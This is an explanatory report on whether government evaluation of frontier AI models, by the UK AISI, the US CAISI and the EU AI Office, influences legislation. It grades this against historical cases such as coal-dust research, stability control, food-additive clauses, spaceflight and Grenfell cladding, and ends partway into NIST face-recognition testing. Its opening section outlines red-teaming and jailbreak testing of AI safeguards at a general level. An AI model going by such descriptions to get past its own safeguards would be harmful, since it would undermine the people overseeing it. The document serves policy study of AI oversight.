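# Does government testing of AI models shape the law?

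## What state model evaluation is, and how to tell whether a finding shaped a law

In state model evaluation, a government body tests an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. The testers work mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Britain founded a testing institute in November 2023, and the United States soon had one too. The European Union instead wrote a power to test into its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the member states. Ministers defended the work partly by arguing that a state should understand a technology before it writes rules for it. If testing is how governments learn what to legislate, some laws should reflect what the testers found, and this can be checked against the record.

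The check is harder than it sounds, because a law can come after a test and owe it nothing.

### What the testers do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of roughly its first year. In the least resource-intensive method, testers ask the model a set of questions about a field such as chemistry, and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric that specialists wrote. The testers calibrate this automatic marker against scores from human experts. Question sets cover a lot of ground quickly, but they don't reflect how people use chatbots in real life, and AISI warned against making strong claims from such results alone.

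Agent tasks come closer to real use. Testers connect the model to software that lets it use tools and recover from errors, then give it a job with many steps. AISI often uses the "capture the flag" format from computer security, in which testers hide a marker somewhere in a target computer system. The model succeeds if it gets in and finds the marker, which a computer can score automatically.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get something harmful or surprising out of the model. They may follow a script, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a loose goal (AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. Testers learn more this way than from a question set, but it takes skilled people many hours, and they usually try each scenario only once. Human uplift studies are slower still. One group attempts a task with the model's help, and the testers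 compare them with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

Safeguard tests instead examine the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model past its safeguards, and record what worked and how much effort it took. A finding that a model can help plan a cyberattack is an argument for a law controlling who gets the model, or whether anyone does, while a finding that its safeguards are weak is an argument for requiring better ones.

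Evaluators have little time, particularly when a developer grants pre-deployment access, letting an outside body test a model before release. AISI therefore tried testing in tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they found something worrying, staff spent another week or two on manual work, and a large jump in ability could justify several weeks of full red-teaming. AISI called this approach a work in progress and did not yet know how often the quick tests would miss something that slower ones would catch.

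A model may have abilities that the testers fail to draw out, and a user with better prompts or software may succeed later. A positive result is therefore more conclusive than a negative one. A negative result means only that these testers did not get the model to do the task in the time they had. AISI judged the science too immature to certify any system as safe. It had begun to look for capability thresholds, which are test results, set in advance, that should trigger some action. Those would be far easier to write into a statute than general alarm.

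### Who the testers are, and what they may demand

AISI is the largest of these bodies to have developed without legal powers. The minister responsible for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that it had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. All of that testing depended on the developers' consent, because AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

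The UK government chose not to make the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a regulator. In its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute also would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. AISI can test, advise and publish, but it cannot order a company to do something and punish it for refusing, as a regulator can. Acting on the results is up to ministers and Parliament. Critics now see this as a fault. MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called AISI disconnected from regulatory action. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed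 the lack of a power to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 the government renamed it again, so its current mandate appears under the title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under that mandate, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assesses foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The mandate gives it no power to demand a model, set a binding requirement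 or impose a fine. CAISI may still produce findings that lead to rules, but it was not set up to look for them.

The EU AI Office is a different kind of institution. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lets the Office evaluate a model for two reasons. It can check whether the provider is obeying the Act when the documents the provider has supplied are not enough to tell. It can also investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Office's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

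*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how far that access goes. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and for everything the provider's own employees can reach. It may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the testers. Under Article 101 of the Act, a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

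A finding can also have direct consequences. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the provider reduce the risk. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers can be fined for not complying with either request. This is a trigger clause, a provision that attaches a legal consequence to a stated kind of finding without a new decision by lawmakers. It is a soft trigger because the Commission can choose whether to act.

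So far the Office has used these powers gently. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* the Commission said it preferred to start with technical talks with providers. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In late November it was still inviting experts, through a *Call for participants*, to a January 2027 workshop on how evaluators might work inside a company for long periods. Europe has the strongest legal right to test, but it wrote that right into law before the Office had done any testing under it, whereas the British and American bodies tested first, without such a right.

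### What can follow a test

Four different things can happen after a finding, and people who want to show that testing works are apt to count them all together.

The most important outcome here is a binding rule, meaning a statute, a regulation or a legally enforceable order. A voluntary commitment is weaker because a company that breaks one may be embarrassed but does not break the law. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) reported an example from September 2026. A developer may also change its model after a test. AISI suggests fixes to the companies whose safeguards it examines, and when the US institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced plans to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Such changes may do more for public safety than a statute would, but they do not change the law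 or bind other companies.

The fourth outcome is a law about the evaluation body, such as an act that gives AISI the right to demand access to models. This law would also bind developers, but it would settle who may test models without setting how safe a model has to be. A parliament could pass it because testers had found something alarming, or because it wanted testing to begin.

### What it means to use a finding

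Public policy scholars have worked on this sort of problem for half a century. They usually start with Carol Weiss, who worked extensively with the US government and in 1979 published a paper describing seven meanings of research use in policymaking. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises each one. Later scholars built on her list and arrived at the three meanings that researchers now cite most. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, a study protocol from a distant field, gives their standard definitions.

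In instrumental use, policymakers base a specific decision directly on the research. For example, a legislature might read that testers can jailbreak every model they try, and then require developers to meet a minimum standard for safeguards. Conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, changes how people see a problem without settling what they do about it. Officials who had thought of AI mainly as a source of biased decisions might read a series of test reports and start to think of it as a security matter. In symbolic use, policymakers make the decision first and then use the research to justify it.

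Weiss expected little instrumental use. She argued that a commissioned study can decide a policy only if the decision is well defined and depends on information. The findings must also be clear, reach the right people before they make up their minds, and not conflict with strong political interests. She thought most studies passed "without leaving any discernible mark" on policy. Weiss was writing about social science, and a model test has some advantages over a social survey, since it can produce a finding as clear as "We got past the safeguards in six hours." But the conditions about timing and political interests are no easier to meet for AI than they were for welfare policy.

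One of her original seven models, the tactical model, is worth keeping alongside the later three. In it, an agency uses the fact that research is under way to deflect criticism, whatever the research finds. A government that answers every demand for an AI law by pointing to its testing programme may be learning in good faith or putting the law off, and the two look much alike from outside for the first few years.

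### Four questions and three grades

To connect a particular finding with a particular rule, one can start from either end. Newson, King and colleagues (2018), in *Looking both ways*, reviewed 144 studies that tried to link health research with health policy, and these split almost evenly between studies of what a piece of research had achieved and studies of what had gone into a policy. Researchers who trace forward keep a single study in view but easily lose sight of everything else that moved the policymakers. Those who trace backward see the crowd of influences and often cannot pick out one study in it. Either way there is no control group, no second Britain in which nobody ran the test. Newson and colleagues suggest combining the two directions, and four questions do that for AI testing:

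- Did the finding come first?
- Did lawmakers have it, and did they cite it?
- Does the content of the rule match it?
- What else could explain the rule?

Whether a test came early enough to shape a law depends on when lawmakers settled the wording, which may be long before the vote. A clause that was already in a draft cannot have come from a later test.

Lawmakers do not automatically see what a government institute finds. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The same day, a minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about an AISI result on how fast models' hacking abilities were growing (Narayan, 2026). Citing the result proves that the minister had it, but not that it changed any decision, since a minister who had already decided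 to act would have quoted it too.

A match between a test finding and the content of a law is often the better evidence of influence, because it is harder to fake. If testers find weak safeguards and the law then sets a standard for safeguards, the finding may have shaped the law. But accidents, elections, lobbying and other countries' laws can produce the same clause, so the search for other explanations has to start with the rule and trace where it came from.

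The answers determine which of three grades a provision receives. A provision is *traced* to a finding if the finding came first, lawmakers cited it as a reason for the provision, the provision deals with what the testers found, and no other cause is enough to explain it. The link is *plausible* if the finding came first and either a citation or a match in content connects it with the provision, but part of the chain of evidence is missing or another cause would explain the provision equally well. There is *no link* if the finding came too late, or if neither the public record nor the content connects the two. Grades apply to individual provisions rather than whole statutes, because a long act may contain one traced clause among fifty that have no link to any test.

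### An invented case

Suppose that government testers break the safeguards of a new AI model in six hours and publish the result in March. The following January, a hospital's scheduling agent, which runs on another company's model, misreads an instruction and deletes a week of appointments. No jailbreak was involved. Two months later, parliament passes a law requiring AI developers to report serious accidents to a ministry within three days. Members talk about the hospital throughout the debate and never mention the test.

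The only evidence for a link is that the finding came before the law and lawmakers could have read it. They did not cite it, and a duty to report accidents does not address safeguards that fail in six hours. What happened at the hospital explains both the law's timing and its content, so the grade is "no link".

If the hospital accident had not happened and everything else were the same, the grade would still be "no link". Removing the obvious rival explanation would leave the law without a known cause, which is not evidence that the test shaped it.

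If the hospital accident did happen, but the law also required developers to report any jailbreak that defeats their safeguards, a link between the test and that clause would be plausible. The accident could explain why parliament acted that spring, but not easily why the law had a clause about jailbreaks. Somebody would have had jailbreaks in mind, perhaps because of the test, or perhaps because of a newspaper story or a company's own report.

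If the committee that drafted the clause then writes in its report that it did so because testers had needed only six hours, the clause counts as "traced". The accident-reporting duty next to it in the same act still counts as "no link".

The grade would drop from traced to no link if an earlier draft, dated two months before the test, turned out to contain the jailbreak clause word for word. The committee would already have had its clause and used the six-hour figure to defend it, which is symbolic use. If the earlier draft had instead contained a weaker clause that the committee tightened after the test, the tightening could still count as traced.

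### What the method misses

The grades depend on public evidence, and much of the communication between testers and ministers is private. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. A private briefing can change a minister's mind and leave no trace in any debate. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. If the office had kept it private, nobody outside could have assessed it. In the United States, CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, and any classified results from other agencies are not public. A grade of "no link" therefore means that there is no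 link in the public record, and some of those grades will be wrong.

Conceptual use is easy to miss for a different reason, which is that it happens slowly and through many reports at once. A law in 2028 might owe a good deal to tests from 2025 without citing any of them. It is also possible to overestimate a test's influence. A politician can easily quote a government laboratory whose work changed nothing, and a committee that writes "because of the test" may be giving a neater account of its decision than what happened. In the invented case, the jailbreak clause would have kept its grade of "traced" without the earlier draft.

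A finding's influence is hardest to detect when it prevents a new law. A reassuring result may persuade a minister to drop a bill, or a developer may fix a fault so quickly that demand for a rule fades. In both cases the finding shaped the law by keeping it as it was, so there is no clause to trace back to the finding.

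## 1910 to 2024: When other technical agencies' findings became law, and when they did not

Governments have tested AI models for only about three years, and a finding can take far longer than that to become law. Older technical agencies have worked long enough for us to know whether some of their findings became law. The same four questions and three grades apply to those findings, and they help separate the testers' influence on the law from the effect of an explosion or a deadline.

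### Coal dust

Accidents killed more than 2,000 American coal miners a year in the decade before 1910, according to *1910* (2015), a short history by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Explosions caused a minority of the deaths but most of the outcry. *Progress In Safety In Coal Mining In The United States*, a government circular, reports that gas and dust explosions killed 2,338 people between 1906 and 1910. The worst explosion, at Monongah, West Virginia, in December 1907, killed more than 360.

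In 1910, the U.S. Congress created the Bureau of Mines as a research body that could investigate accidents and run experiments. But section 5 of the founding Act denied the Bureau's staff "any right or authority" to inspect or supervise mines in the states. The UK government placed much the same limit on its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023.

According to *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, one of the Bureau's first projects was to find out why coal mines exploded. Most people in the industry believed that coal dust could not explode unless gas was present. Government engineers had already exploded coal dust in a test gallery, but many observers doubted that such a short gallery could reproduce conditions in a mine. So the Bureau leased 38 acres at Bruceton, near Pittsburgh, and opened the Experimental Mine there, according to CDC's *History of the Mining Program*. An early experiment showed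 that coal dust could carry an explosion without methane. This was alarming because miners who trusted the old belief were packing loose coal dust into their blasting holes.

To stop coal-dust explosions from spreading, miners covered the floor, walls and roof of a tunnel with powdered limestone, known as rock dust. A blast then lifts the stone along with the coal dust, and the stone absorbs enough heat to put out the flame. The Bureau could only recommend rock dusting, but many companies adopted it and some states required it. In 1933 the country had only one major explosion disaster. Rock dust was not the only reason, since the Depression had also cut coal production, but the research very probably saved lives long before any federal rule.

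The federal rules came in steps, each within about a year of a disaster. In 1940, three explosions in West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania killed 226 miners. The 1941 Act then gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines but, as MSHA notes, set no safety rules, so when inspectors reported dangerous coal dust at the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois, they had no power to make the company clear it. An explosion there in March 1947 killed 111 men. That summer, Congress passed the first federal standards for soft-coal mines, without penalties, and let them lapse a year later.

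In December 1951 another Illinois explosion, at West Frankfort, killed 119. The Act of 1952 required operators to use rock dust and let federal inspectors close a mine that was in imminent danger. *Coal*, an article on the new law, reports that the Act covered only the hazards behind major disasters, and that by the Bureau's own records those disasters caused less than 10 per cent of coal-mining deaths. Congress left the other hazards to the states, because opponents had argued that federal safety orders would infringe states' rights. Everyday hazards came under full federal control only with the Act of 1969, a year after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78.

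The 1952 rock-dust clause came about four decades after the first Bruceton experiments. A link is plausible because the clause closely matches the finding, and the West Frankfort explosion explains why Congress acted in 1952 but not why it chose powdered limestone. Grading the link "traced" would also require a statement from lawmakers that they wrote the clause because of the experiments. The 1941 right of entry has no link to the coal-dust finding because it dealt with inspectors' powers, not dust.

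### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels by computer when a car starts to spin out or to plough straight on through a bend. In 2003 only 7.4 per cent of new light vehicles in the United States had it. This let analysts at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, compare the crash records of models with the system to those of the same models from earlier years without it.

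NHTSA's study found 35 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes among cars with electronic stability control and 67 per cent fewer among sport utility vehicles with it, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Lauds Driver Stability Systems for Reducing Single Car Crashes by 35%* (2004). NHTSA called the results preliminary. It planned to check whether design changes or driving conditions explained part of the effect, according to Just Auto's *USA government study shows stability control systems reduce accidents*. The insurance industry's research institute released its own study on the same day in October 2004, with roughly similar results. It found about 40 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes and more than 50 per cent fewer fatal ones, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk* (2004).

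Ten months later Congress passed a large highways act with a section on rollovers. The section ordered the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, to set a standard for reducing them that took account of stability technology. The department had to propose a rule by October 2006 and finish it by April 2009. The 2004 study plausibly influenced this section, since it came first and the content fits. But Congress had worried about rollovers since 2000, when tyre failures on Ford Explorers caused a national scandal, and the insurers' study could have supplied the same idea.

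The studies' influence on the rule itself is easier to judge, because NHTSA wrote in its 2006 proposal that it was relying on "our own crash data studies". Those studies now put the reduction at 34 per cent for cars and 59 per cent for sport utility vehicles. With more data, the figure for cars had barely changed and the figure for the larger vehicles had fallen slightly. NHTSA issued the final rule on 6 April 2007, two years ahead of the deadline, and phased it in so that every new light vehicle had to have the system from September 2011. The agency did not wait for the final version of the crash study, *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (Dang, 2007), which was completed in July 2007, three months after the rule.

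The 2007 rule has been traced to NHTSA's findings, which came about two and a half years earlier. This was unusually easy because NHTSA could write the rule itself, without having to explain its results to another agency, and because carmakers were already selling the technology. The study also measured a remedy, and a regulator who learns that a device prevents a third of certain crashes knows what to require. Most of the AI tests described so far show only that something is dangerous, so a regulator would still have to find out what would make it safer.

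### Cancer findings with legal consequences built in

Lawmakers can also decide in advance what legal effect a finding will have. The best-known American example is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958. Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use a food additive, and the FDA may approve only safe additives. Under the clause, no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", or if other appropriate tests show that it causes cancer. Once the FDA accepts such a finding, it must refuse or withdraw approval. Congress wrote a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

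The Delaney Clause sets no dose threshold, so it bans a chemical that causes tumours in rats only at enormous doses as well as one that causes them at the levels people eat. Critics have objected to this for decades. The law also became stricter in practice without any change to its wording, because chemists could detect contaminants at parts per million in 1958 and later at parts per billion. The FDA approved two dyes because it considered their estimated lifetime cancer risks, at most one in 9 million and one in 19 billion, trivial. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court agreed that the risks were tiny but ruled against the agency because Congress had left no exception for trivial risks.

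Defenders answer that the ban should be rigid. Scientists in 1958 could not name a safe dose of a carcinogen, and they still disagree about the safe dose for many substances. If an agency can weigh each risk case by case, the company that makes the product may also pressure it in each case, and a flat ban gives companies less to lobby about.

Congress can still intervene, though. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in rats fed a diet of 5 per cent saccharin. No other artificial sweetener was then sold in America, and people with diabetes and drinkers of diet sodas complained loudly. Within the year Congress had suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. It renewed the suspension repeatedly and dropped the label in 2000, by which time researchers had concluded that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people. In 1996 Congress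 also removed pesticide residues from the clause.

An agency with a duty to act can also delay for decades. The FDA concluded in 1990 that the dye Red No. 3 caused thyroid tumours in male rats, and it ended the dye's use in cosmetics. The trigger clause set no deadline for ending its use in food, and the FDA withdrew that approval only in January 2025, after campaigners had petitioned. In doing so, it explained that the rats' tumours arose in a way that does not occur in humans. The order can still be traced to the finding, as nearly all orders under a trigger clause can, because the agency has to cite the finding in order to act.

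California's voters created a faster mechanism in November 1986, when they approved Proposition 65. It requires the state to publish a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm and to revise it at least once a year. A chemical can get onto the list through findings by the state's own expert panel or by certain outside bodies, including the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the World Health Organization's cancer agency in Lyon. Twelve months after a listing, businesses must warn people before exposing them to the chemical. After twenty months, they may not discharge it into sources of drinking water. Fines can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty. A finding by the agency in Lyon can therefore lead to a legal duty for businesses in California without a vote by legislators.

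The complaint about dose applies less to Proposition 65 than to the Delaney Clause. The state lists chemicals without regard to dose, but a business need not warn about an exposure that poses no significant risk. For cancer, the regulations define this as no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. The business has to prove that its exposure is within that limit, however, and posting a sign costs less than hiring a toxicologist. Many businesses therefore post the sign, and the signs are so common that customers cannot tell a serious hazard from a trivial one. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, which forms when beans roast, but the state exempted coffee a year later.

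The clauses therefore make a finding harder to shelve, but lawmakers must guess years ahead which findings will matter and how strong they have to be. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act avoids the guess by letting the Commission decide whether to act, which leaves some risk that a finding will be shelved.

### The learning period for spaceflight

In 2004 Congress took nearly the opposite course with private human spaceflight. It gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over the safety of people on board, but in the same Act barred the agency from using most of that authority for eight years. The law now calls this the "learning period", a term that advocates of a similar pause in AI regulation later borrowed. Passengers must give informed consent after the company tells them in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the spacecraft.

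Under an exception to the ban, the FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice, but only after the feature or practice has killed or seriously injured someone on board or contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so.

Congress had more than one purpose for the pause. Congressional staff told RAND, a research organisation, that they wanted companies to have time to explore the safety of different designs before rules limited their options. GAO, the congressional watchdog, describes the aim as limiting regulatory burdens on an emerging industry. A pause may limit those burdens even if companies don't use the time to explore safer designs.

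Congress has moved the end date seven times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) and the notes to *51 U.S.C. Chapter 509*.

| Year of the law | End of the learning period |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 2012 |
| 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| 2023 | 9 March 2024 |
| 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
| 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
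| 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

Congress had a reasonable basis for the early extensions. SpaceNews reported that it extended the period because too few people had flown to provide any experience on which to base rules. Only 15 licensed or permitted commercial flights carried people from 2004 to the end of 2020, but 27 did from January 2021 to June 2024.

The 2015 Act also required an independent review of whether the industry and the government were ready for regulation. Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) carried it out for RAND in *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. They found that standards bodies had written some relevant standards, but that after nearly two decades of learning the industry had not adopted any single set for passenger safety. Each company had its own practices, which the reviewers could not assess directly because the companies treated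 them as trade secrets.

The reviewers also could not measure progress. Congress had set an end date for the learning period but no test of whether any learning had taken place. In 2017 the FAA had drawn up indicators of readiness, such as how much safety data companies share, but many were too loosely defined for a scientific assessment, and the FAA had set no targets. Most of the people the team interviewed found the indicators vague, "perhaps deliberately so", in the review's words as quoted by Payload. Hardly anyone could say what result would show that it was time for rules.

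The review did not find that the moratorium had helped to produce standards, measures or readiness. It recommended letting the moratorium expire and giving the FAA more resources. The FAA agreed that it was time to let it expire, and suggested that the absence of rules might have slowed the industry's work on standards, since companies had less reason to agree on any. But all the American operators on the FAA's advisory committee wanted the moratorium to continue, and the committee thought the industry would be ready only when flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned Congress that premature rules could freeze designs at an early stage and hold back safer ones.

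The companies could also point out that no paying passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight by May 2025, so nobody can show that the pause has led to a passenger's death. But the record is short, and it includes a Virgin Galactic test flight that broke up in 2014, killing one pilot and injuring the other. That is one catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital launches, or 2.8 per cent. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to show that the estimated risk of losing the crew is below 1 in 270. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts accidents and the second is calculated from a design, but the gap between them gives no reason to think the learning is over.

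The 2014 crash met the conditions of the exception, but the FAA issued no new passenger-safety rule. The accident investigators made eight recommendations but did not ask for such a rule. Congress extended the ban five times after RAND published its review, but those extensions were not based on the review's findings, which weighed against extending it. Twenty years after the 2004 Act, no passenger-safety rule could be traced to anything the government or the industry had learned.

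### The cladding test of 2001

The British government commissioned a test, got an unmistakable result and did nothing with it. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which investigated the London fire that killed 72 people in June 2017, used files and the recollections of the officials involved to reconstruct what happened in its final report (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024).

The test was a response to an earlier fire. In June 1999 flames climbed the outside of Garnock Court, a block of flats in Scotland, and one resident died. A parliamentary committee investigated and found that the small laboratory tests then in use were not fully effective at showing how cladding would behave in a fire. It recommended that cladding should either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. It also said that reasonable precautions should not have to wait until a fire killed many people.

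The department responsible for building rules left the existing standard, Class 0, in its official guidance (Approved Document B) and mentioned the full-scale test as an alternative. Class 0 mostly concerned the surface of a panel. A civil servant's briefing to the minister described none of the committee's recommendations as substantial and left out the part about non-combustible materials.

The department did pay for research. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that became a commercial organisation in 1997, ran 14 full-scale tests in 2001 and 2002. It also ran the small-scale tests on 11 products that manufacturers sold as Class 0, and only four met the standard. Neither BRE nor the department contacted the manufacturers of the other seven.

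One of the four that passed was an aluminium composite panel, made of two thin metal sheets with polyethylene, a plastic, between them. In a small-scale test the metal can shield the plastic from the flame, so the panel looks safe. In the full-scale test BRE fixed the panels to a tall rig and lit a wooden crib at the bottom. The fire passed the temperature limit within three minutes, and molten aluminium began to fall. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test facility. The test was meant to last half an hour, but staff stopped it and put the fire out before the sixth minute, The Independent reported.

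Sarah Colwell, the BRE scientist who led the project, was shocked. She and her manager, Debbie Smith, understood that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings. They put it more mildly in their report of September 2002, where they called the panel an "aluminium sheet", wrote that it had met Class 0 but had been among the worst performers in other tests, and suggested that the matter might need further consideration. BRE saw its job as presenting data and left the department to judge what the data meant. Anthony Burd, the official who received the report, seems to have expected BRE to explain how serious the result was.

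So each side waited for the other, even though one official, Brian Martin, had worked for both organisations at once. The department issued no warning, did not find out how many buildings had the panels and kept Class 0 in the guidance. An official told the inquiry that the suggestion of a review "just got missed", according to Inside Housing's *Recommendation to review guidance following catastrophic test on Grenfell-style cladding*.

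Witnesses disagreed about how much the department had understood. Smith testified that it knew the panels should never go on buildings above 18 metres, according to Dezeen's *UK government told Grenfell cladding was dangerous 15 years before fire*. Moore-Bick and colleagues were not convinced that the danger had been as clear to officials as to the scientists, and they found no evidence of a deliberate decision to ignore it. They concluded that the department had shelved the results and then forgotten them. In June 2017, Smith and Martin attended a meeting where the government asked experts whether the cladding on Grenfell Tower had been fit for its purpose, and neither mentioned the test. The public learned of the test through a leak to the BBC in 2021.

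The government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new tall residential buildings in late 2018, 17 years after the test. The grade is "no link" because officials had forgotten the result, and the fire, together with a new round of full-scale tests in the summer of 2017, is enough to explain the ban. The ban does cover exactly the kind of panel that had burned so fiercely, but a close match between a finding and a rule is good evidence of influence only if someone still remembered the finding when the rule was made.

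### Publication, duties, deadlines and disasters

Four features help explain why the outcomes differed. The table uses Red No. 3 and a typical Proposition 65 listing to represent the trigger clauses.

| Case | Finding to rule | Published? | Legal duty to act? | Deadline? | Disaster before the rule? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal dust | About 40 years | Yes | No | No | Yes | Plausible |
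| Stability control | 2½ years | Yes | Yes, from 2005 | Yes | No single one | Traced |
| Red No. 3 in food | 35 years | Yes | Yes | No | No | Traced |
| Proposition 65 | 1 year from listing to warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Traced |
| Spaceflight | No passenger-safety rule by 2024 | In part | No | Only for the ban | One fatal test flight | No link |
| Cladding | 17 years | No | No | No | Yes | No link |

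Publication would probably have mattered most in the cladding case. An architect or fire officer could have understood a photograph of those flames without the department's help. Yet the Bureau of Mines exploded coal dust in front of invited audiences, and a federal rule still came only four decades later. Publication lets outsiders press for a law but doesn't oblige anyone to write one. The same was true of the US government's later tests of face recognition.

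The quickest rules came when an agency had both a duty to act and a deadline. The FDA had a duty to act on Red No. 3 but no deadline, and it took 35 years. For spaceflight, the law only set a date after which the FAA would be allowed, but not required, to propose rules, and Congress could move that date with a line in an unrelated bill. In the stability control case, the deadline may have mattered less than it appears, since NHTSA finished two years early and might well have acted without one.

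Disasters can lead to new rules, though not every accident does, as the 2014 spaceflight crash shows. They are also a poor guide to what those rules should contain. After West Frankfort, Congress legislated against explosions but left most causes of miners' deaths to the states. The Bureau's work gave Congress sensible measures to enact once the explosion had made it willing to act. BRE's work could have done the same in 2017 if anyone had remembered it, and the government would not have needed to repeat the experiment.

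These features are also hard to separate from who did the testing. NHTSA and the FDA could act on their own findings, while the Bureau of Mines and BRE had to persuade someone else to act, as AISI must now. One case is not enough to show whether stability control went smoothly because of the deadline, because of NHTSA's powers, or because carmakers were already selling it.

These five cases also don't give a success rate, because they weren't chosen at random from the many thousands of tests that government agencies have run. Famous cases leave out both successes and failures. Historians seldom write about routine tests that promptly led to safety standards. The cladding result came to light only because 72 people died and an inquiry went through the department's papers. If officials shelve a result and no disaster follows, the result stays unknown and isn't counted as a failure.

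## 2019 to 2026: Government tests of face recognition and the rules that followed

Governments have tested face recognition for longer than almost any other use of AI. NIST, the US measurement agency, has run public tests since the early 2000s, two decades before it had an institute for general-purpose models. Because of this long record, face recognition is the area of AI where test findings are most likely to have shaped the law.

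### How the software matches faces, and how it fails

Face recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system treats any pair of photographs that scores at or above it as a match.

One-to-one matching compares two photographs to check a claimed identity, as a phone does before it unlocks. One-to-many matching compares one photograph with a database, as when police search for a suspect's face among mugshots.

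A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. On a phone, a false negative makes the owner try again, while a false positive lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false positive can make an innocent person a suspect. Raising the threshold for declaring a match produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

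### The NIST study of December 2019

Much of the early argument about biased face recognition relied on studies of a different technology, software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Those studies found that it did badly on Black women. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, pointed out that such software does not recognise people, and tested face recognition software instead.

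They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa photographs, pictures from applications for immigration benefits, and border-crossing images. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the rest the team used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries with little history of long-distance immigration.

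The team then compared the groups' error rates at a fixed threshold, because nearly all real systems use the same threshold for everyone. Most academic studies had instead held the false positive rate constant and compared only false negatives, which hides any difference in false positives.

False positive rates varied more between groups than false negative rates did, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100, compared with usually less than 3. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, the highest rates were for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Some algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, reversing part of the pattern. This suggests that the training photographs matter, though Grother and colleagues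 did not investigate causes.

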